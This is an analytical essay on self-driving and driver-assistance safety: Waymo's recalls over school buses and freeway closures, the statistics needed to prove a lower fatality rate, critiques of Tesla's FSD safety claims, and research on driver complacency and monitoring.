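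NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, prompted by a media report of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta on September 22. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which the car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing in front of it. Atlanta's schools recorded six more. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they might slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. By mid-November it had already finished installing the software update that was supposed to fix the problem.

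The violations continued. School Bus Fleet reported complaints from Austin school officials that Waymo kept operating regardless. Another Waymo car passed a bus there on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 cars to determine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

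These failures are rare relative to Waymo's mileage, which in Austin alone had reached 21 million rider-only miles by June 2026. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, as at least five did on January 12. A fair judgement would compare the shares of stopped buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers pass illegally. Waymo usually replies that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but crash statistics do not include cars that pass a bus without hitting a child.

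Waymo's release criteria cover compliance with traffic rules and call for success rates per encounter for the rules it considers most important. This check should have found the problem. Perhaps the test scenarios did not include the right buses, or the cars met a target that was too low. Waymo has not published the targets, so nobody outside the company can tell which.

### The child in Santa Monica

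In January 2026, a student got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She ran into the road in front of that car and behind a large Chevrolet Suburban, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press's account of the NTSB's preliminary findings. A Waymo car coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to pull over, and it waited there for the police.

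Both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. At 17 mph, a car that brakes hard needs about 14 feet to stop even if it reacts instantly, so whether it could have stopped in time depends largely on how far away she was when she came into view. The investigators may also consider whether 17 mph was slow enough beside a line of stopped cars near a school. This hazard exists in every city, so staged expansion could not have removed it, only helped train the software to slow down for it.

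### Closed lanes and hand signals

On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars in California drove into active construction zones on freeways. Waymo temporarily restricted its freeway driving and made changes. In June it recalled more than 3,800 cars (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

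Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight more times. On November 9, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident that week, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly went onto the shoulder. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every state, though the order covered only California.

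On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The other concerns junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software to address this on November 6. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes and described both recalls as a way to strengthen its driving, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

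Because Waymo limits where its cars can go, it could respond quickly, giving up freeways within days while continuing on ordinary streets. But the regulator acted first, six months after the May incidents and after a round of fixes had failed.

Launching city by city is a good way to find problems specific to each city. But school buses, roadworks and police officers are much the same everywhere, and all of Waymo's cars use the same driving software, so a mistake in handling any of these can affect every city at once. Opening another city may not expose the mistake, and it adds cars that may repeat it. In October 2026, a month before the freeway ban, the press reported that Waymo planned to increase its fleet to 20,000 cars.

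## What can be learned from miles driven in public

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's customers had driven about 12 billion miles on FSD by late July, according to a post by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of AI, reported in Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*. Both companies treat this mileage as evidence, which a developer can use either to find and fix failures or to show how safe the system is. One video of a car driving past a school bus is enough to expose a fault. To show that the system is safe, the developer has to compare its rate of serious crashes per mile with a fair standard, which takes a great many miles because serious crashes are rare.

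### Finding failures

A Reuters investigation of May 28, 2026, which Carrier Management republished, described how Tesla looks for failures. The reporters interviewed a former engineer and nine former data labellers, who marked up video from customers' cars to train FSD. About 300 people were doing this work in Utah by the time Tesla launched its robotaxi in Austin. The interviewees recalled clips of cars failing to pull over for emergency vehicles, failing to brake on freeway off-ramps and hitting animals at speed. A team in California, nicknamed the "trauma team", reviewed near-misses with pedestrians. In some clips the driver took over at the last second because FSD had not recognised someone in a crosswalk. Crash statistics leave out moments like these, so public use was giving Tesla valuable information.

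Tesla's priorities determined how it used the information. Four former employees said that managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One project, on sunlight obscuring the cameras, began after a video showed light from a passenger's watch blinding a camera. Five said the clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and managers treated as a minor problem. Reuters did not see the videos, and the employees spoke from memory. If they are right, customers' cars supplied more evidence of failure than Tesla was able or willing to act on.

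Seven of the labellers said they would not trust FSD to drive them. Their accounts are good evidence of the kinds of mistakes FSD makes, but not of how often it makes them, because the labellers watched clips Tesla assigned to them rather than a representative sample of trips.

### How many miles it takes to show safety

The simplest case is a car that has never killed anyone. Suppose its true death rate is r per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−rn). A long run without a death is therefore unlikely if the car is dangerous. Statisticians often ask for that chance to fall to 5%, which they call 95% confidence. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

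miles needed = −ln(0.05) / death rate ≈ 3.0 / death rate

Test cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are less deadly than the average American vehicle. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, based this figure on the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A car exactly as deadly as the average would still cover that distance without a death about one time in 20. The study estimated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

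If the car has killed someone, the developer needs more miles, enough that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of causing so few deaths. If m is the number of deaths expected at the human rate over that distance, the chance of one death or none is e^(−m) × (1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is 4.74. The chance of two deaths or fewer is e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2), which falls to 5% when m is 6.30.

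| Deaths so far | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |

These distances would show only that the car is no worse than the average human-driven vehicle. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. If a car were 20% safer, developers would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the fleet of 100 would need 518 years to drive that far. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the same test for injuries takes 161 million miles.

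Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They recommended simulation and other kinds of testing, pilot programmes before widespread use, and regulations that officials would revise as evidence came in. Their conclusion supports a limited public release, because developers cannot prove in advance that their cars are safe. Waymo argues more strongly for release, citing another RAND study that modelled releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers and found that this prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But that result applies only if the cars really are slightly safer, and showing this from deaths alone takes billions of miles.

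The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini made this point about Kalra and Paddock's work in a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. But developers change the software constantly. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because separating them by version would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions. It notes that researchers also pool several manufacturers' systems when they study automatic braking. Pooling gives a fair average of the past, but a new version can still have a new fault. When version 15 of Tesla's FSD arrived in November 2026, customers had driven all of their 12 billion miles on earlier versions.

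### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's total is about 4 million miles short of the 275 million, even if its cars have never been in a fatal crash. With one death, the requirement would be higher and Waymo would be about 164 million miles short. I would not put much weight on the exact threshold, because it depends on which year's death rate is used. RAND has also used the 2015 rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 267 million, and Waymo has passed that. The national rate is also a poor standard for Waymo, because it covers rural roads, freeways, lorries and motorcycles.

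Waymo considers its mileage too low for statistically significant results on deaths, and it does not publish deaths as a separate category. It instead reports more common outcomes and compares the number of its vehicles in such crashes with the number expected for human drivers.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
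| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. These figures include every such crash, regardless of who was at fault. The reduction was smallest for rear-end collisions, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Waymo had 88 rear-end collisions with an injury, against 169 expected. At junctions, it had 15 crashes with an injury, against 404 expected.

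### How Waymo built the comparison

The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each county where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense areas. The human rate for crashes with any injury is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a company that drove mostly in San Francisco would look unsafe if compared with the Phoenix rate.

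Waymo also counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, for both its fleet and human drivers. In 2022 US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. A fleet's record lists each of its cars that crashed, so comparing it with the number of human crashes would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it was.

Many human crashes never reach the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor contact. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury by nearly half. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in these crashes would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The 32% figure is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so if some of those also go unreported, the human rates are too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it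 appears.

Waymo's staff wrote the main study behind the method. It covered 56.7 million rider-only miles and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Independent reviewers examined the method for the journal, but the current figures, which cover almost five times as many miles, come from Waymo's website. Anyone can download the data and match each crash to a federal report, though the mileage comes only from Waymo.

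Waymo's cars are newer than most cars on the road, but their age explains little of the difference in insurance claims between Waymo and human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles of Waymo's driving with claims for recent models driven by people. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury.

Waymo's cars had three serious-injury crashes on city streets, against a human benchmark of 58. The benchmark would have to be nearly 20 times too high to explain that gap, and none of the known biases is close to that size. The transport writer David Zipper still argued in early 2026 that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver (Fortune, 2026). He is right about deaths and about companies that publish less than Waymo, but Waymo's record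 makes his doubt hard to sustain for serious injuries on city streets.

### What Waymo's figures leave out

The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive people, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to compare them separately, so nobody could have used the figures to foresee the problems in construction zones that led California to bar it from freeways.

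Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a driver swerves to avoid a stopped robotaxi and hits a tree. This rule is reasonable because police reports do not list uninvolved vehicles either, but it leaves out one way that hesitant driving can cause harm.

Other harms involve no crash. In a letter to NHTSA dated June 16, 2026, the Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal listed several that the federal crash data omit: stalled vehicles blocking emergency services, sudden stops, traffic violations and near-misses (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They cited news reports that five Waymo cars had blocked emergency workers during a shooting. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, the delay does not count toward the robotaxi's crash rate, however serious the result. The senators asked NHTSA to make companies report such incidents along with their mileage,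 fleet size and the data behind any public safety claim.

### Tesla's figures

The senators wrote mainly about Tesla. In July 2025 its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, began promoting FSD as ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers about the method behind the claim, and ten considered it misleading marketing.

Tesla's figure compared crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away. Many towed vehicles have not been hit hard enough to set off an airbag, so the comparison made the average American driver look much worse. Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan and former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups, and Tesla's advantage fell to about three times. In November 2025 Tesla dropped Autopilot, which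 drivers use mainly on highways, from its figures but kept comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes.

| Comparison | Miles between crashes, as a multiple of the comparison group |
|---|---|
| FSD or Autopilot, airbag crashes, against towed-vehicle crashes in all US vehicles (Tesla, 2025) | 10 |
| The same for FSD alone (Tesla, from November 2025) | 7 |
| FSD or Autopilot, airbag crashes, against airbag crashes in all US vehicles (Benedetti) | About 3 |
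| FSD against manual driving (Elluswamy, July 2026) | 2 |

The advantage shrank as the comparison became fairer. Even the threefold figure compares Teslas that are 4.1 years old on average with a national fleet averaging 12.8 years. Older cars often lack automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, which prevent crashes in Teslas whether or not FSD is on. Benedetti warned that his result did not mean FSD was three times safer.

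Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, and neither Tesla nor NHTSA commented on the senators' letter, according to Carrier Management. But Tesla defends its method on its website, arguing that the towed-vehicle data are the closest match among three federal sources because they do not depend on whether anyone was hurt. This doesn't explain why Tesla ignored the airbag information in the same source. Its better argument is that the national average is secondary, and that the most valid comparison is between Teslas on FSD and manually driven Teslas, which report crashes in the same way.

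That comparison removes the differences in crash definition and most of the difference in the cars. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence to European regulators, reports that FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. If the figures are sound, the benefit is substantial, although well below the claim of ten times. Tesla also gave European regulators the inflated US figures. The Dutch regulator said it had not relied on them and had done its own extensive testing, according to a Reuters report on Euronext.

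### Which miles drivers choose

Drivers choose when to turn FSD on, and they use it more on highways, which are much safer per mile than other roads. In 2025, North American customers drove 63% of their FSD miles on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles in Teslas with active safety features. Small local roads made up 4% of FSD miles and 11% of manual miles. Tesla estimates that the average American vehicle has a major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles elsewhere. At those rates, switching from the manual mix of roads to the FSD mix would cut major collisions by about a sixth, even if the driving were no better.

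Tesla handles this in its European evidence by comparing each type of road separately. But Tesla acknowledges there that these comparisons do not control for weather, heavy traffic, darkness or difficult manoeuvres, any of which could affect when people use FSD. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) gives the example of sun glare, which reportedly makes FSD switch off. The person then drives the hardest part of the trip, and any crash there may count against manual driving.

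Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before it, while federal reporting uses 30 seconds. So if a driver takes over from a car in trouble and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual. Koopman also knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data because the car was too badly damaged. Missing data would make Tesla undercount serious crashes whether FSD was on or off, so it distorts the comparison with the national average more than the comparison between Teslas driven with and without FSD.

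Tesla does not publish death rates either. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that federal data showed 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, a record, and that four were fatal. FSD use was growing fast, so the crash rate could have fallen even as the number of crashes rose. Critics can check Waymo's calculations, but outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla's crash rate fell, because NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage.

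Tesla's tests in Europe show that a clean record over a short distance proves little. Its engineers drove more than 793,000 miles with FSD on in eight countries and attributed no collisions to the software. Under the formula for zero failures, that record rules out only rates worse than about one collision every 265,000 miles. Tesla estimates that the average American vehicle collides less often than that, even off the highway.

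### Driver and software together

All of these FSD figures measure a person and a computer driving together. Tesla accepts this, and in its European evidence it lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for its low collision rates. The figures are a fair measure of how safe a supervised Tesla is, but they are much weaker evidence about the driverless cars that Tesla wants to sell.

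A supervised car crashes when the software makes a dangerous mistake and the driver fails to correct it, so its crash rate is roughly the rate of dangerous mistakes multiplied by the share that drivers miss. Tesla's published record gives only the product of the two. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion North American miles, or one every 5.3 million. Two very different systems could produce a record close to this:

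| | Dangerous mistake every | Driver catches | Crash with a driver every | Crash without a driver every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50,000 miles | 99 in 100 | 5 million miles | 50,000 miles |
| System B | 500,000 miles | 9 in 10 | 5 million miles | 500,000 miles |

These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that every uncorrected mistake ends in a crash. System B would match Tesla's estimate for the average American vehicle off the highway, while System A would crash ten times as often. More supervised miles would make the 5 million figure more precise but would never distinguish A from B.

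Tesla has the data to tell which driver takeovers prevented a crash. Kalra and Paddock noted in 2016 that each time a driver takes over, engineers can work out afterwards what the software would have done and whether it would have crashed. Two large screens in Tesla's Utah office displayed the miles between drivers' interventions. One former employee told Reuters that the number went up and down "like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Tesla later claimed a 25-fold improvement with version 15.

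Supervised miles can still be very good for training. FSD learns by imitating careful human driving, and a driver who takes over shows when the software was probably wrong and demonstrates a better response. Taking over can also prevent a crash, so the company can learn from the mistake with little harm. But then nobody finds out how the mistake would have ended, which the company needs to know before it removes the driver.

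Reuters reported that Tesla filmed the streets in the service area for months before the Austin launch, and that its labellers marked up traffic lights, signs and pick-up points. One former employee said that Tesla had trained the car for a restricted zone and "you can't get creative outside of that". By the end of September 2026, the service had covered nearly two million driverless miles. That is less than 1% of the distance it would need to cover without a death to show that it was no deadlier than the average American vehicle.

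## Why people stop watching a system that usually works

Drivers tend to miss a larger share of a car's mistakes as the car makes fewer of them, because someone who has seen a machine do well for months has less reason to keep watching it. Psychologists described this problem in factories and aircraft decades before Tesla released Autopilot, and researchers have been filming it in ordinary cars since 2016.

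### The job that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants that run a continuous process. A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the rest, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited to watching and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

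Experiments published in 1950 showed that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators do not check a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants often tried to keep operators attentive by making them fill in a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approval prompts in AI agents may have the same weakness.

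Taking over from an automated system depends on skills that fade without practice. An expert who has spent months monitoring may be a beginner again, yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. They also need to know what is happening at that moment. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, while a driver looking up from a phone may have a second or two. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the most operator training. Uber gave its operators three weeks of training, while Tesla relied mainly on a manual.

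Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds and without warning. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. By this standard, supervised driving on city streets is a doubtful design. Drivers have an advantage over plant operators because they can see the road directly and most learned to drive by hand. But Bainbridge warned that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills from years of manual work, which later generations would not have. People who learn to drive in cars that steer themselves may likewise lack manual driving skills.

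Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) later reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that people also become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not prevent it. This explanation seems to fit the Tempe crash better than boredom alone, because the operator had a television programme competing for her attention and had been monitoring for well under half an hour. Partial automation exposes drivers to both problems, because it makes driving dull and frees their hands and eyes for something else.

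### Why a better system can be more dangerous

A supervised car's safety depends on both the software and the driver, so a less watchful driver can cancel out an improvement in the software. In the invented figures below, a rescue is the driver stepping in to correct a dangerous mistake. Dividing the miles between needed rescues by the share the driver misses gives the miles between unrescued failures.

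| System | Needs rescue every | Driver misses | Unrescued failure every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 100 miles | 1% | 10,000 miles |
| Improved version, equally watchful driver | 1,000 miles | 1% | 100,000 miles |
| Improved version, less watchful driver | 1,000 miles | 20% | 5,000 miles |

The software in the last row makes a tenth as many mistakes as the early version, but the driver is 20 times as likely to miss each one, so twice as many go uncorrected. The improvement would make the car safer only if the driver missed fewer than 10% of the mistakes. The driver also gets less practice, because someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would step in about 120 times with the early version and at most 12 times with the improved one.

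This effect has a limit, because at worst the driver never steps in. Once the software needs help less than once in 10,000 miles, it is safer than the supervised early version even if the driver is asleep. The danger is greatest before that point, when the software is good enough that drivers stop paying attention but still needs them to step in. Before Tesla released version 15 of FSD, Guy Mangiamele, who runs the car-testing company AMCI Testing, praised the software's progress but expected it to get something wrong after perhaps "500 miles or 1,000 miles", according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*. Even at the outside estimate for version 15, drivers would have to catch about nine in ten dangerous mistakes to match the average American vehicle off the highway, if every missed one ended in a collision.

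The 20% is the weak point of the calculation. Laboratory research supports the idea that people miss more failures as failures become rarer, but the road studies have recorded where drivers look and what they do with their hands, not how often they fail to step in when the system makes a mistake.

### What cameras in the car recorded

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers, ran two of these studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab. In each, the researchers lent volunteers a car fitted with cameras to use as their own for about a month.

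In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied 29 drivers of a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the research, so the team grouped the drivers by whether they drove before the first update, between the two, or after the second. They used video to measure how much of their time on highways drivers spent eating, grooming, handling a phone or operating the car's controls.

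| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, Groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second half of the month they were more distracted with it, as you would expect if trust grows with success. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Its drivers did more highway driving and used the automation more, and their training emphasised its benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limits. Group C also had the most insistent warnings, which evidently did not keep the drivers' attention on the road. The researchers could not separate the effects of these differences.

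The figures for groups A and B in weeks 3 and 4 are less reliable because they come from so little driving. Group B's 24.7% is based on about 36 minutes on Pilot Assist across the whole group, and group A's 18.8% on about an hour. Group C used the system for nearly 26 hours over the month, so the evidence that some drivers are distracted for a third of the time is stronger than the evidence that distraction grows. In weeks 3 and 4, all three groups were less distracted when the car controlled only the speed and they still steered than when they used Pilot Assist.

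The share of time that Group A drove on Pilot Assist with both hands off the wheel also rose, from 0.5% to 6.2%. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which carries a correction for errors in the original data, reports that these drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off over the month. In the later analysis by Reagan and colleagues, the 17 is a comparison with driving by hand, and the increase over the month is a bit under tenfold.

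The other study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The car issued 3,858 reminders to put a hand on the wheel during the 12,161 Autopilot miles analysed. At that time Autopilot checked only for steering torque. Between the first and fourth weeks, first-stage reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while reminders that escalated to louder alarms fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to stop the reminders before they escalated.

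Drivers' behaviour around the reminders changed too. In the first week, they already had a hand on the wheel in 80% of cases when a reminder began, so many reminders went to people who were doing what the manual asked. By the fourth week, this had fallen to 43%. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner once the reminder ended, and the share of time they spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by nine percentage points. In about 3% of cases, they nudged the wheel with a knee or another body part.

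The reminders drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder, but only 56% of the time during it, as they looked at the message on the car's central screen. Afterwards the figure rose to 74%. The distraction was brief, since a reminder lasted about three seconds on average, but the reminders did little to make drivers more attentive than before.

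The sample was small and mostly male, and Mueller and colleagues analysed only the moments around reminders. In about a third of the first-stage cases, the video did not show where the driver was looking. The study is therefore better evidence that people learn a system's timing than of how attentive Autopilot drivers are overall.

### Overtrust and deliberate misuse

A driver who watches the road but wrongly assumes the car will brake for a parked lorry trusts it too much without breaking any rule. A driver who hangs a weight on the wheel to fool the torque sensor, knowing the manual forbids it, deliberately ignores the car's limits. Researchers do not use the word "misuse" consistently. Parasuraman and Riley, in a well-known paper on automation, define it as overreliance itself, while the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) separates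 unintentional lapses, such as mind-wandering, from intentional misuse, such as texting or watching videos.

Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used FSD for years before he crashed into oncoming traffic in 2026. Carscoops reports that he had bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly believing that the system was on. He said afterwards that he has "zero worries" at 20 mph with the system driving. He trusted FSD so much that he did not check whether it was on.

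Intentional misuse and overtrust are hard to separate in many crashes. The NTSB treats Walter Huang, who was probably playing a game on his phone before the Mountain View crash, as a clear case of intentional misuse. But few people would play a game at highway speed unless they believed the car could manage without them, so Huang probably misused the system because he trusted it.

The right remedy depends on why a driver stops watching. Clearer information about a system's limits may correct a mistaken belief, but it will not change the behaviour of someone who already knows the rule, though locking that person out of the system might. Neither measure does much for a driver who is looking straight ahead and thinking about something else, because Mueller and colleagues note that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

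### How a harmless lapse becomes the rule

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped. Engineers had found damaged rings after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. Each time, NASA and its contractor examined the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return made the next damaged ring easier to accept.

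The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, people mostly followed their organisation's procedures, and what they regarded as normal shifted a little with every flight. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to stay on schedule.

Drivers get the same misleading feedback from lapses that do no harm. With the improved system in the calculation above, a driver who looks away often enough to miss a fifth of the rescues would cover 5,000 miles on average before a lapse mattered, or about five months of driving at 12,000 miles a year. Until then, every trip seems to confirm that looking away is safe.

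Managers can become less cautious in a similar way. Uber dealt with its operators' phone violations one by one and kept sending operators out alone. None of those violations had killed anyone. Tesla asked less of drivers over time. It first told them to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, and Musk later said that FSD might allow texting, depending on traffic.

Vaughan's idea fits regulators less well. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop performance standards for driver monitoring and then make them mandatory. By March 2026 NHTSA had done research but written no standard, and the NTSB replaced its request with a more specific one. An agency can be slow because it lacks staff or agreement, not because it has come to see the crashes as normal. NHTSA came closer to Vaughan's pattern in 2020, when it declined to check whether Level 2 systems stayed within their limits. It did so partly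 because an attentive driver was supposed to handle whatever went wrong, although investigators had already attributed several deaths to inattentive drivers.

Vaughan's concept is easier to apply after an accident than before one. Most organisations tolerate some lapses, and most of those lapses never lead to disaster, so finding them in a company's past does not prove that they caused its crash. The concept is more useful as a warning that a record without accidents is weak evidence that the supervision is working.

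### What reminders, cameras and lockouts can do

Carmakers can reply that better monitoring would bring drivers' attention back, and the Tesla study gives them some support. Drivers who ignored every reminder lost automatic steering for the rest of the trip. There were nine of these lockouts in the first week, four in the second, two in the third and one in the fourth, so they seem to have taught people to respond sooner. But the trend depends heavily on one driver, who had 12 of the 16 lockouts, and three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to turn the system back on.

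Mueller also thinks that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but don't necessarily make them pay attention. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that if a car trains people to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "then that's exactly what they'll do".

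A camera that tracks the driver's eyes should be harder to fool with a nudge of the steering wheel. In March 2024 IIHS began rating the safeguards in partial automation. To earn a good rating, a system must, among other things, monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position. If the driver's eyes are off the road or their hands are not ready to steer, the car should give visual and audible alerts within ten seconds, Fortune (2024) reported. Before 20 seconds have passed, it should add a third alert or begin to slow down. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems, of which one was rated acceptable (Lexus Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor. None met all the driver-monitoring requirements, though Ford's came close.

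The two fatal BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated had happened in the preceding weeks. BlueCruise, Ford's system, allows hands-free driving only on approved highways, and a camera watches the driver's eyes. In San Antonio, Texas, on February 24, 2024, a Ford travelling at almost 75 mph hit a car stopped in its lane and killed that car's driver. In Philadelphia, on March 3, another Ford hit two stopped cars and killed both of their drivers. Neither Ford driver braked or steered before impact.

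The San Antonio driver was using the car's central screen. In the last five seconds he looked back and forth between the screen and the road, spending 1.0 to 1.6 seconds on the screen each time and 0.4 seconds or less on the road. Each glance at the road restarted the countdown to the next alert, but none was long enough for him to recognise the stopped car. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

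The Philadelphia driver was impaired and driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. She was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another person sit in the same position in an identical car and look at a phone held there, and the monitoring system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The NTSB still considered Ford's combination of gaze and torque monitoring better than torque monitoring alone.

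Stricter rules would address both faults. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, requires a top-rated system to warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within any 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The system must also detect a phone held near the top of the wheel. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the ten-second limit, but he had already received alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, so it is uncertain whether another warning would have saved the other driver.

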